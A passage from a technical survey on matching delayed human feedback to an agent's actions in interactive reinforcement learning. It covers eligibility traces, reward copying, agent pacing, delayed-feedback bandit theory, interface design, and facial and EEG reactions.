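The original COACH failed to learn to reach the block reliably, sometimes because it got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did. Deep TAMER reached the block about as reliably as Deep COACH after a few attempts, but on the walking task it often stopped and sometimes turned left and right in a loop. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the loops to overlapping credit windows. Their Deep TAMER spread each signal over actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds old, so a left turn and the right turn after it shared much of the same feedback. This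 is consistent with the blurring that Deep TAMER's loss produces, and suggests that a short trace can be safer than a wide window when the agent often switches between opposite actions. But the two algorithms also use feedback differently, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the credit rule alone.

### When COACH with a trace converges

COACH is called "convergent" because of a proof that applies when the feedback equals the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the trainer gives the advantage, the task's immediate reward, or a 1 or 0 for whether the action was the one the trainer wanted.

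Their variant, E-COACH, doesn't let the trace fade. It multiplies feedback at step $t$ of an episode by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor. Over an episode of $L$ steps, the total change to the policy is

$$\alpha\sum_{\tau=0}^{L} \gamma^\tau f_\tau \sum_{t=0}^{\tau} g_t \;=\; \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{L} \gamma^t g_t \sum_{\tau=t}^{L} \gamma^{\tau-t} f_\tau.$$

The left side adds up the signals, each multiplied by everything in the trace. The right side regroups the same terms by action, so each action gets the discounted sum of all feedback that followed it. If the feedback is the task's reward, that sum is the action's return, and the update matches REINFORCE, a standard method with known guarantees. Shah and colleagues used this to prove that E-COACH converges for all three kinds of feedback, and tested the algorithm with simulated feedback in a 10-by-10 grid. The regrouping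 treats the policy as constant during an episode, although the algorithm changes it after every signal.

They also argue that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy when the feedback is a reward or a binary signal (1 or 0), because it ignores $\gamma$. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6. With a trace that doesn't fade, COACH counts left as 14 and always chooses it. The argument is weaker for a trace that fades, because COACH then counts left as $4 + 10\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\gamma$ would give the right choice here, though COACH would still weight early and late steps of an episode differently from how the theory weights them.

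The proofs assume consistent feedback that arrives immediately. Late feedback turns out to be less harmful to this kind of update than to a feedback model, at least in principle. Suppose a mistake draws a −1 that arrives after the agent's next decision, when it turns right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. Suppose also that each action has one adjustable preference. If the agent turns right, the misplaced −1 lowers its preference for turning right by 0.2. If it turns left, the same −1 raises that preference by 0.8. On average the change is

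$$0.8(-0.2) + 0.2(0.8) = 0.$$

The misplaced blame adds noise but doesn't bias the policy, whereas a feedback model would learn that turning right is bad. The mistake is still in the trace, so the agent learns from it. If the shift is too long, the signal arrives before the mistake has entered the trace, so the mistake gets no blame. That is a good reason to choose a shift near the trainer's fastest responses, as MacGlashan and colleagues did.

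This cancellation happens only if the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and the trainer's signal doesn't depend on what the agent does after the mistake. Deep COACH breaks the first condition because it always takes the most likely action, so that trainers can follow its behavior. The TurtleBot's version of COACH also lost the cancellation, because it changed the preference for the chosen action directly, without the offsetting changes in the example. As a result, misplaced blame fell most heavily on the actions the robot took most often.

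### Copying rewards back to earlier actions

The largest live test of an idea based on traces, Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), used a much simpler rule. The test took place in CerealBar, a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards in a 3D world. A person typed instructions, such as where to go and which card to pick up, and an agent carried them out. The person could press a positive or negative button at any time.

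The system recorded when each action became visible on the person's screen and moved every feedback signal back by 0.2 seconds. If the adjusted feedback fell between the start of one action and the start of the next, the first action received a reward of +1 or −1, depending on the feedback's sign. This rule gave a reward to 63.1 percent of actions.

Suhr and Artzi gave rewards to more actions by copying each reward, at full strength, to the actions before it, stopping at the previous reward or after eight actions. Suppose the person presses "bad" during the sixth action and "good" during the tenth. Actions 1 to 5 then receive −1, and actions 7 to 9 receive +1. In COACH, by contrast, the "good" would also give some credit to the sixth action, which the person had marked "bad".

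Suhr and Artzi added a few exceptions after looking for common errors in their data. They didn't copy a negative reward from the action that ends an instruction, since stopping there may have been the only mistake. They discarded the actions that came after a punished card selection or deselection. They also discarded praise for an action that completed an invalid set of cards.

With these rules, 82.2 percent of actions had a reward. The error rate stayed at about 7.0 percent, which Suhr and Artzi estimated by checking the actions and feedback for 100 instructions by hand. The rules add about 19 rewards for every 100 actions, and one or two of those are wrong.

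Copying also partly compensates for a shift that is too short, as 0.2 seconds probably is for most responses. If a signal is assigned one action too late, the intended action can still receive a copy as long as it has no reward of its own, but the later action keeps the misplaced reward.

Suhr and Artzi compared the two rules by deploying both agents at the same time for five rounds of 200 games per agent. After each round, they retrained the agents on all the data collected so far. In round three, the agent with copied rewards followed 80.3 percent of instructions correctly, compared with 78.1 percent for the agent trained with the simple rule. The simple-rule agent then caught up. They concluded that filling in missing rewards mattered less than their early experiments had suggested. The comparison also combined copying rewards with discarding suspect feedback, so even the brief lead may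 not have come from copying alone.

A longer experiment used copied rewards throughout and covered 46,573 instructions. Over its 11 rounds, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 82.1 percent. Suhr and Artzi later deployed the first and last agents side by side, and the agents scored 70.4 and 83.6 percent, so roughly a fifth of the original gain came from users learning to work with the agent. This is strong evidence that feedback from ordinary users can improve an agent even when the rule for assigning it to actions is rough. Together with the five-round comparison, it suggests that an agent with plenty of feedback gains little from a rule that assigns feedback to more actions.

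### Traces that peak later

A trace can have a better shape than the exponential one. In Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, several traces form a chain, and each takes its input from the one before:

$$e_1 \leftarrow \lambda e_1 + g_t, \qquad e_2 \leftarrow \lambda e_2 + e_1, \qquad e_3 \leftarrow \lambda e_3 + e_2.$$

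The learner uses only the last one. An action takes time to work its way along the chain, so its weight rises before it falls. In continuous time, a chain of $n$ traces that each fade at rate $\alpha$ gives an action of age $x$ a weight proportional to

$$x^{n-1} e^{-\alpha x},$$

which peaks at $x = (n-1)/\alpha$. This is a gamma curve with shape $n$ and scale $1/\alpha$, so the curves that Palmer and colleagues fitted to response times correspond to a chain of two or three traces. For the calibration example, three traces with a fading rate of 5 per second and a shift of 0.3 seconds would put the peak at 0.7 seconds.

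Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues modeled how brains learn from late signals and tested the chains on simulated tasks with constant delays. In one, a network classified handwritten digits that changed every 0.2 seconds, but the error signal for each digit arrived late. An ordinary trace worked well with delays up to two seconds and broke down at four, while longer chains kept accuracy high up to ten. On photographs, the ordinary trace did worse at every delay tested. A version of the game Space Invaders was harder still, and even the best chain scored at most half as much as a learner that remembered the delayed moment perfectly.

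Longer chains did better because their narrower peak suits a constant delay. A trainer's delay varies, so the best chain would be only as narrow as the trainer's delay distribution. No one seems to have tested a chain with a live trainer. The chain's main advantage is that it needs no record of recent actions. This matters more for a brain than for an ordinary computer, which can store recent actions and weight them by any curve.

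Recent systems for live feedback have mostly moved away from traces. Traces were originally used partly because trainers respond to only some actions, a problem that GUIDE's continuous ratings remove. For late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues weight the learned costs equally at every step in the window instead of fading older ones, so an old error can receive most of the blame. Comparing segments alone didn't determine the costs precisely enough, so they also added random noise to the supervisor's actions and trained the cost to match the size of the noise.

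## Pacing the agent and designing the interface

A credit rule has to work with whatever actions the agent takes. A designer can make credit easier to assign beforehand by slowing the agent down, so that fewer actions could have prompted each piece of feedback, or by giving the trainer a way to point out the action they mean. These measures take time, and some of them change the task.

### Longer and repeated actions

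Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, which made its control coarse. At the speeds Knox and colleagues chose, one turn covered up to 21 degrees and one forward move up to 11 centimeters, and the robot could not change course partway through. Long actions also allow few decisions. The shortest training run had 4.7 minutes of active learning, enough for at most 188 actions. The TurtleBot takes that many actions in about six seconds.

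Nexi took time to pick up speed, which sent some feedback to the wrong action. It also meant that the robot turned further when it repeated a turn than when it had just switched to one, so the trainer was judging movements of different sizes that the software recorded as the same action. Longer actions reduce this difference because the robot spends a smaller part of each one speeding up.

At the start of training, the predicted feedback for every action was zero. The robot, Nexi, picked an action at random and repeated it until the trainer responded, so the first signal could only be about that action. An agent could wait for feedback like this throughout training, but the trainer would have to keep pressing the button to let it move on, even when satisfied, and it might drive into a wall if the trainer was distracted. Nexi's remote had a separate button that stopped the robot and turned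 off learning.

With this setup, Knox taught the robot five behaviors relative to the movable object.

| Behavior | Active training | Whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the object and stop in front of it | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Stop about two feet away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Turn to face away from it | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
| Turn from side to side unless it is close in front | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
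| Move as if the object behind the robot repelled it | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

The first behavior took so much longer partly because Knox later had more practice, a better teaching strategy, and an alarm that sounded when the motion-capture cameras lost sight of the object. Before the team added the alarm, sessions failed most often because Knox didn't realize the robot was acting on an outdated position. His feedback was then about a situation the robot had not recorded, which no correction for delay could fix. Knox was the paper's first author and the only trainer, and the team reports no comparison with shorter actions. So the study shows that an expert can train a robot at this pace, but it doesn't measure how much the pace helped.

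### Slowing down when the agent is unsure

An agent can save time by slowing down only where it needs feedback. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) tested this with a virtual dog that moved one square at a time through a house. Trainers rewarded or punished the dog until it carried out a command such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The agent treated their feedback as evidence about which task they had in mind.

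Let $p_a$ be the learner's probability that action $a$ is the best one in the current state. Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a,$$

which is zero when the learner is certain. The time between moves, in seconds, was

$$T = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{1 + e^{-10(H - 0.5)}}.$$

A dog took 0.51 seconds when it was certain of its next move, 0.72 seconds when it had two candidate moves at 90 and 10 percent, and 1.81 seconds when two moves were equally likely.

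In the main experiment, 60 online workers each trained two dogs on three tasks. Some dogs always took 0.5 seconds per move, some always took 2 seconds, and others adapted their speed. The adaptive dogs learned in significantly less time than the slow ones, with a similar number of moves. They took about as much time as the fast ones but needed significantly fewer moves. The share of tasks that people taught successfully didn't differ significantly between speeds. People gave feedback more often when the adaptive dogs were moving slowly, as Peng and colleagues had hoped.

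This is good evidence that pace affects how much feedback people give. The study did not measure whether the feedback was also matched to the right move, so that is less clear. Peng and colleagues chose their fastest speed with Hockley's average response times of 0.54 to 1.09 seconds in mind. An average response to the start of a half-second move would therefore arrive one or two moves late, while a two-second move leaves enough time for most responses. The slower dogs may have needed fewer moves because feedback was matched to the right move more often, because they received more feedback per move, or both.

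The extra time helps match feedback to the right move only if it comes after the trainer has seen the uncertain move. A dog that hesitates before that move and then hurries on to the next gives the trainer no more time to respond than a fast dog does.

Trainers also tended to prefer a constant speed, mostly because it made the dog easier to predict or control. Of the 87 percent who preferred one kind of dog, 73 percent chose the one with constant speed. Telling trainers that speed reflected the dog's confidence led them to give more feedback, but the dogs learned about as quickly as without the explanation.

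### When the task cannot wait

Nothing happens in the dog's house between moves, so slowing down or pausing only makes training take longer. A simulator with moving objects can also run in slow motion without changing the task, because the agent and the physics slow down together. At quarter speed, trainers' delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds would vary by only 0.1 seconds of simulated time in Mountain Car. Shifting feedback back by the best fixed amount would then match it to the right step 83 percent of the time instead of 37.5 percent. But a training run would take four times as long, and trainers might find it harder to judge whether the car has enough speed.

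A physical robot can slow its own movements but not gravity. Suppose a robot has to balance a one-meter pole on a hinge. If the pole starts at rest one degree from upright and the robot does nothing, the pole's angle in degrees after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$\cosh(3.84\,t).$$

That is 3.5 degrees after half a second and 23 degrees after one second. If the robot must hold each action for a full second, it will probably drop the pole however well the trainer teaches it. Pausing doesn't help either, because the pole keeps falling. Even where a robot can safely move slowly, it may learn a policy that fails at full speed, when momentum matters more. Peng and colleagues left physical robots to future work.

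### Learning from sums of late rewards

Bandit theory explains why acting in long stretches helps. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. There are no states, so each option's average reward stays the same from round to round.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a version in which rewards arrive late and without labels. An advertiser, for example, may see the day's total sales without knowing which advertisement led to which sale. If the choice in round $l$ earns a reward $R_l$ that arrives $\tau_l$ rounds later, the learner sees only

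$$X_t = \sum_{l \le t} R_l\,\mathbb{1}\{l + \tau_l = t\},$$

the sum of all rewards that arrive in round $t$.

Suppose option A always pays 0.2, option B always pays 0.8, and every reward arrives five rounds late. If the learner switches every five rounds, all of B's rewards arrive while it is playing A, so A looks like the better option. If it switches every ten rounds, both options appear to average 0.5. If it switches every 100 rounds, A appears to average 0.23 and B 0.77, close to the true values, because only 5 percent of the rewards in each stretch are credited to the wrong option.

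The algorithm, called ODAF, works in phases:

1. It plays each remaining option many times in a row.
2. It averages the rewards that arrived while it was playing each option, over all phases so far.
3. It permanently drops any option whose average falls too far below the best one.
4. It halves the gap that it tolerates and starts the next phase.

One version also plays a surviving option between phases and ignores the rewards that arrive, so late rewards from a dropped option don't distort the next phase.

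By the end of phase $m$, the algorithm must have played each remaining option about

$$n_m = \frac{C_1 \log(T\Delta_m^2)}{\Delta_m^2} + \frac{C_2\, m\, \mathbb{E}[\tau]}{\Delta_m}$$

times. Here $T$ is the total number of rounds, $\Delta_m$ is the tolerated gap, $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is the expected delay, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first part averages out the randomness in the rewards, and the second makes up for rewards that arrive during the wrong stretch.

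This is why the designer has to know the expected delay, or at least an upper limit on it. Rewards arrive with no record of their individual delays. If the assumed delay is too short, the stretches will be too short, and misplaced rewards may cause the learner to drop the best option for good. An upper limit is enough because if the assumed delay is too long, the learner only tries poor options for extra rounds.

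*Regret* is the expected reward that the learner gives up by not always choosing the best option. Pike-Burke and colleagues proved that ODAF's expected regret is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]\log T\right),$$

where $O$ leaves out constant factors. A learner with immediate rewards would also have roughly the first term, so the second is the price of the delay. It grows so slowly with $T$ that its cost per round shrinks toward zero. If the designer also knows the longest possible delay and it isn't too long, the $\log T$ disappears. The bound then grows at the same rate as an earlier one for learners that know which option earned each reward.

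The constants still matter in practice. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two options that paid off 50 and 60 percent of the time, over 250,000 rounds. ODAF's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret of a method that knew where each reward came from. In one test with highly variable delays averaging 50 rounds, a version of ODAF that accounted for the variance dropped the worse option only near the end. At one round per second, that test would take a trainer 69 hours.

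### Rewards that arrive in pieces

A trainer may press a button several times over a single action. In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2022) studied a harder problem of this kind, in which each choice causes a loss spread over up to $d+1$ rounds. The losses need not follow fixed probabilities and may be as unhelpful to the learner as possible.

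One method plays each option for at least $2d+1$ rounds in a row and learns only from the last $d+1$. With $d=3$, each stretch lasts at least seven rounds. Only the first three can include losses from the previous option, so the last four reflect the current option alone. The method also randomizes the length of each stretch so that losses fixed in advance can't be concentrated in the rounds it ignores.

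The regret is of order $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$, and no method can do much better. For learners that see each delayed loss separately, it is of order $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$. With $K = 4$ options and $d = 20$, losing the labels nearly doubles the regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. This penalty applies to every round, unlike the one in Pike-Burke and colleagues' bound.

Much of the difference comes from allowing such unhelpful losses. *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) also spreads each reward over several rounds, but draws its total from a fixed distribution for each option. An adapted version of ODAF then has a regret of at most $O(\sqrt{KT\log K} + Kd\log T)$, so the delay again adds a separate term that grows slowly with $T$.

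For Mountain Car, with feedback up to four steps (0.6 seconds) late, the $2d+1$ rule gives stretches of at least nine steps (1.35 seconds). This happens to be close to Nexi's 1.5 seconds. With a live trainer, however, ignoring feedback early in each stretch would lose useful feedback, because people have most reason to respond just after the behavior changes.

### What changes when the agent has states

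A bandit learner can play the same option a hundred times under the same conditions, but a robot that keeps turning left soon faces a different way, and turning left may no longer be right. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* that a learner can at best take the same action every time it returns to a given state, with no guarantee that it will return often enough.

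They proved a guarantee for the case where the learner sees a separate total for each state. It still doesn't know which visit or action earned the reward, but if it keeps to one action per state for long enough, most of that state's total will come from that action. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(DS\sqrt{AT} + d(SA)^3\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ also leaves out logarithms, $d$ limits how much reward can arrive late, and $D$ measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The guarantee fails if the designer sets $d$ too low. Even with only 100 states and four actions, $(SA)^3$ is 64 million, so this says little about a training session of a few minutes.

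Mondal and Aggarwal's method requires knowing which state the trainer is judging, and an ordinary feedback button doesn't record that. Trainers also break the assumption that an option's average reward stays the same. They grade improvement, get tired, and may stop responding to an action they have praised repeatedly. So although the theory supports continuing each action for longer than the feedback delay, its regret bounds don't apply to live training.

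### Feedback that comes before the action

Slowing the agent down doesn't help when a signal is about something the agent hasn't done yet. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports how often this happened in a virtual kitchen where people taught an agent to bake a cake. Trainers could click on an object to give a reward about it. The instructions called these rewards feedback, but eight trainers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object the agent had used.

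The clearest cases of guidance were rewards for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf. Leaving it there didn't help bake the cake, so the trainer was almost certainly telling the agent to pick it up next. Clicking on objects may have encouraged such guidance, so people with a plain pair of buttons might give less of it.

Holding a signal back and assigning it to the agent's next action would work for some praise, but it could make a warning discourage the behavior the trainer wanted. If the trainer shouts "No!" as a robot approaches a stairwell and the robot turns away, the turn would receive the negative signal.

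A better solution is for the agent to show what it is about to do and let the trainer respond to that. Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012) worked on this approach in *Learning from feedback on actions past and intended*, and the Nexi team planned to use the robot's expressive abilities to signal its intentions. A trainer could then reject a harmful action before the robot took it.

Responses to the robot's intended action are hard to tell apart from late responses to its previous action. If delays range from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the robot could wait 0.8 seconds after an action, show its intention, and wait another 0.8 seconds for a response. This would separate the two kinds of response by time alone, but would add 1.6 seconds to every action. Separate buttons for "what you just did" and "what you are about to do" would avoid most of the wait, if trainers used them correctly.

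### Letting the trainer mark the moment

Trainers can click on an object to show the learner what their feedback is about. Timing cannot provide this information, but a click does not show which moment the feedback refers to. The kitchen agent's learning algorithm ignored the clicks. Many trainers used them at first and stopped when the clicks seemed to have no effect, so an interface that asks for this extra information should visibly use it.

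For a fast agent, the trainer could instead stop the task, replay the last few seconds and mark the action they meant. Unlike an ordinary button press, a mark identifies both the state and the action. The trainer could also mark the beginning and end of a stretch of behavior.

Replay takes a lot of time, however. Watching the last four seconds at quarter speed takes 16 seconds. At that rate, 100 signals would take 27 minutes, and the roughly 1,000 signals that Deep TAMER's trainers gave in 15 minutes would take more than four hours. It makes more sense to ask for a mark only when the credit is split between actions that differ, such as a mistake and its correction.

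Even then, the marks won't be exact, as the GAINS operators showed when they marked the same recordings several times. Stepping through a recording frame by frame might be more precise, but the agent's steps may not match the units in which people think. *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) describes this problem for people who advise an agent on what to do. Because people and computers work at different speeds, it is hard to translate a person's idea of one choice into the agent's steps. Replay also shows trainers how things turned out, which may lead them to blame a reasonable action for a bad result.

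### Turning ratings into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* still collects live ratings but converts them into preferences between clips. Ji and Chen wanted a better model of the ratings for training the agent after the person leaves. They divided the ratings into overlapping windows of ten ratings (five seconds) and compared every pair of clips within a window. The clip with the higher rating counts as better, but if the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie.

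A reward model $r$ then learns to predict these comparisons using

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

the probability that clip $A$ is better than clip $B$. If a trainer becomes stricter and lowers every rating in a window by the same amount, the comparisons don't change.

Comparing clips doesn't correct for late ratings, and it can make them affect a larger share of the training data. Suppose nine of the ten clips in a window are equally good and the fifth is a mistake, but every rating lands one clip late, so the sixth clip gets the low rating. Of the 45 comparisons in the window, all 17 that involve the fifth or sixth clip are wrong, including the one between them, which labels the mistake as better. Predicting ratings directly would leave two wrong labels out of ten.

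With feedback from the 15 GUIDE trainers who scored highest on the cognitive tests, the method beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. A second version, in which reward models trained on different people's feedback vote on each comparison, did best with both groups. Voting can average out errors that differ between trainers, but it can't remove a delay they all share.

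Ji and Chen motivate the method by showing that the same person often rated similar clips very differently, which they attribute to changing standards. Late ratings could produce the same pattern, since each would partly reflect what happened before the clip. But performance fell when they removed the windows and compared ratings from any point in the session. Changing standards would explain that drop, but a constant timing error would not, because it affects nearby and distant comparisons alike.

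Comparing the average ratings of longer stretches would reduce timing errors. If ratings are half a second late, about 10 percent of those assigned to a five-second stretch belong to the previous one. But an average doesn't identify which action within the stretch was good. Bandit theory leads to a similar trade-off. In *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024), a learner that compares pairs of options using delayed, unlabeled feedback still needs more repetitions when the expected delay is longer.

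## Reading reactions that were not given as ratings

Buttons, sliders and replay marks depend on the trainer deciding to rate the agent. People also react without giving a rating, such as by frowning, having a brain response to a mistake, or taking the controls away from the robot. This implicit feedback can save the trainer work, but its timing differs from that of a key press.

A key press happens at one instant, but a frown builds up, lasts a while and fades, so the designer has to decide which moment to record as its time. The same is true of speech. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to say "no, not that cup" and the speech software passes on the text only at the end, the recorded delay is 1.5 seconds too long. Longer sentences would have larger errors and could be matched to later actions. Recording when the person starts to speak removes this error.

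Reactions can also come before the event, as when someone winces at a car that is about to hit a wall. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* studied four people who used electrodes implanted in their brains to move a cursor, and found that their brain activity changed up to 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to go wrong. But they were controlling the cursor themselves, so the result may not apply to someone watching a robot.

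### Finding the reaction to a known event

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the score, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi.

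Without seeing the game, two of the researchers marked when seven gestures, such as nods and frowns, started and ended in the videos. Frowns tended to go with losses and nods with gains, and the event most often came about 1.47 seconds before the gesture began. Smiles were common but did not tend to go with either. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. That range is more than ten times as wide as the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds often assumed for key presses. Some reactions that seemed to start before an event may have been late reactions to the previous one.

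TAMER starts from a signal and looks back for the action. EMPATHIC starts from an event at a known time $t$ and looks for the reaction around it, using a neural network that estimates

$$P(r \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_{t+\ell}).$$

Here $r$ is the event's reward (+6, −1 or −5), and each $x$ summarizes the person's face and head movements over several video frames. Cui and colleagues tried many windows within the range above. The best one ($k=0$, $\ell=12$) started at the event and included the next 12 summaries. Early reactions may still have helped, because a frown that starts before the event can last into the window. The dataset was also small, so a different window might have worked best for another group of people.

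To work out what the person wants, the software considers all six ways of matching the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and combines the evidence from every event. Suppose that when the taxi first picks up a passenger, the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to rewards of +6, −1 and −5. The second time, it gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If all the matches were equally likely at the start, the probability that passengers are worth +6 is now

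$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

The network ranked the objects significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024) on recordings held back from training. People find this task hard too. Six of the researchers tried to rank the objects from the videos, with the game's graphics disguised. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, and the best scored 0.57.

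In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that changed its behavior in response to their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving randomly. The test was informal, with unpaid friends of the researchers watching at home, so the result is encouraging but preliminary.

When Cui and colleagues used the method to predict how good each individual action was, their networks did no better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because neighboring time steps have almost identical video but different correct labels. Pickups and crashes are easier because uneventful steps usually separate them. So EMPATHIC can learn what kind of event a person reacted to, but it can't reliably choose between actions a fraction of a second apart.

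For a robot arm that sorted objects for recycling, the researchers avoided this problem by averaging the network's output over each whole movement. The resulting ranking of eight movements agreed fairly well with the true one (a score of 0.70 on the same scale). But an average over a movement lasting up to 20 seconds can't show which part people disliked.

### Faces at the moment of a key press

In their Mario study, Li and colleagues used key presses to find the reactions. A camera filmed museum visitors as they trained agents with two keys, and the researchers extracted the video from one second before each press to one second after it. Knox and Stone's example curve has a mean of 0.56 seconds. If a press came that long after the event, the clip would end 1.56 seconds after the event and would barely include the start of a typical frown or nod from the taxi study.

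A neural network then predicted from each clip whether the press was positive or negative. The test was far larger than EMPATHIC, with 498 participants and about 207,000 presses. The network was right 66 percent of the time for people given ordinary instructions. Accuracy was 70 percent for those also told to train with their faces, 73 percent for those who could see how their agent ranked against those of family or friends, and 78 percent for those given both the extra instruction and the ranking.

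Li and colleagues then retrained agents on the recorded games, replacing each press with the network's prediction. In the first three groups, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the true sign of every press.

The experiment still assigned every prediction to the moment of a real key press, so it tested whether software can classify a reaction as positive or negative, but not whether it can find the reaction or match it to an action. A system without keys would also have to ignore smiles unrelated to the agent, which Li and colleagues give as one reason for not attempting a live test.

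### Brain responses to a mistake

When people notice a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*, a characteristic series of dips and peaks in voltage. Its delay should vary less than that of a key press because the person doesn't have to decide to respond or move a finger. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* gives a delay of 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, depending on the task's complexity. If delays varied evenly over that range, actions would need to last about 0.63 seconds for a fixed shift to find the right one 90 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 seconds for key presses.

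That calculation assumes the software has detected the response, which is difficult because a single response is easily lost in the brain's other activity. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) tested live detection without giving the software the time of the error. Fifteen people steered a robot arm toward a target by moving one hand. In 30 percent of attempts, the arm unexpectedly stopped and rose. This movement began 0.21 seconds after the software's command, and the average response peaked 0.25, 0.35 and 0.57 seconds after the movement began.

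Every 18 milliseconds, the software examined the latest 0.45-second window of brain activity. It raised an alarm when two windows in a row looked like an error response. It caught 70 percent of the errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8 percent of the attempts without an error.

The alarms probably came no sooner than a key press would have. The software had learned to recognize brain activity from 0.3 to 0.75 seconds after an error, so most of that period had to pass before it could respond. Each participant's main cluster of alarms fell within one second of the error. The advantages of a brain signal are therefore a steadier delay and less work for the person.

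False alarms matter more when mistakes are rare. At the rates Lopes-Dias and colleagues report, about 69 percent of alarms would be correct if 30 percent of attempts contained a mistake, but only 22 percent would be correct if 5 percent did. False alarms slow learning, but with enough data the agent can still tell good attempts from bad ones. If each alarm counts as −1, an attempt with a mistake receives −0.70 on average, and one without receives about −0.13.

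An arm that suddenly stops is also an unusually clear error. Many mistakes develop gradually and have no obvious starting time. *Effects of augmented feedback delay on neural correlates of feedback processing* found no clear error responses in people practicing a continuous movement with three reversals. Responses to successive errors may have overlapped, but the researchers also found none after the last reversal, where overlap should not have mattered.

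### Training agents on brain signals

Most live training with error-related potentials has used tasks with separate turns. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 laboratory studies, whose average detection accuracies ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent. In one experiment, a robot chose one of three objects and a person tried to guess which from its gaze. The software detected error responses with about 82 percent accuracy and used them to adjust the robot's behavior. Correct guesses rose from 33 percent to between 70 and 90 percent within 10 to 40 rounds, though the person was also learning. In another experiment, a robot learned which action to take for each hand gesture, and learned better when detection was more accurate.

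In tasks like these, the software knows when the result of each action appears, so it only has to classify the brain activity that follows. Continuous control is harder. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, using brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. A neural network estimated the probability $p$ that each two-second recording contained an error response, usually with 70 to 90 percent accuracy. The learner received a reward of $1-p$ in addition to rewards from the task.

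In the last third of training, this agent succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. An agent rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions never succeeded, while one with a detailed hand-designed reward succeeded 54 percent of the time. In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) trained a similar arm for longer. It succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without brain signals, 37 percent when the signals had a moderate weight in the reward, and 14 percent when they had a high weight. The right weight remains unclear because results varied widely in both experiments and the thesis had found that an even higher weight worked best.

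We can learn little about attribution from these experiments because the people in the recordings never saw the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues say they fed the recorded responses to the learner in sequence, but they don't describe how they matched each response to a good or bad movement. Live feedback could not have included a separate two-second recording for each of the agent's 150,000 training time steps, because that would take 83 hours. With a live observer, the recordings for neighboring steps would overlap, and many actions would share one response.

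Slower brain signals make the overlap worse. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used light sensors to measure changes in blood flow in the brain. Recordings from 21 people improved a simulated robot's learning when used to adjust its estimates of long-term value, but not when used to adjust its reward. They write that they "avoid the credit assignment problem" by using four-second windows, and leave correcting for the delay to future work. A longer window does not solve the problem, because four seconds would cover about 120 actions at the TurtleBot's speed.

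### The moments before a takeover

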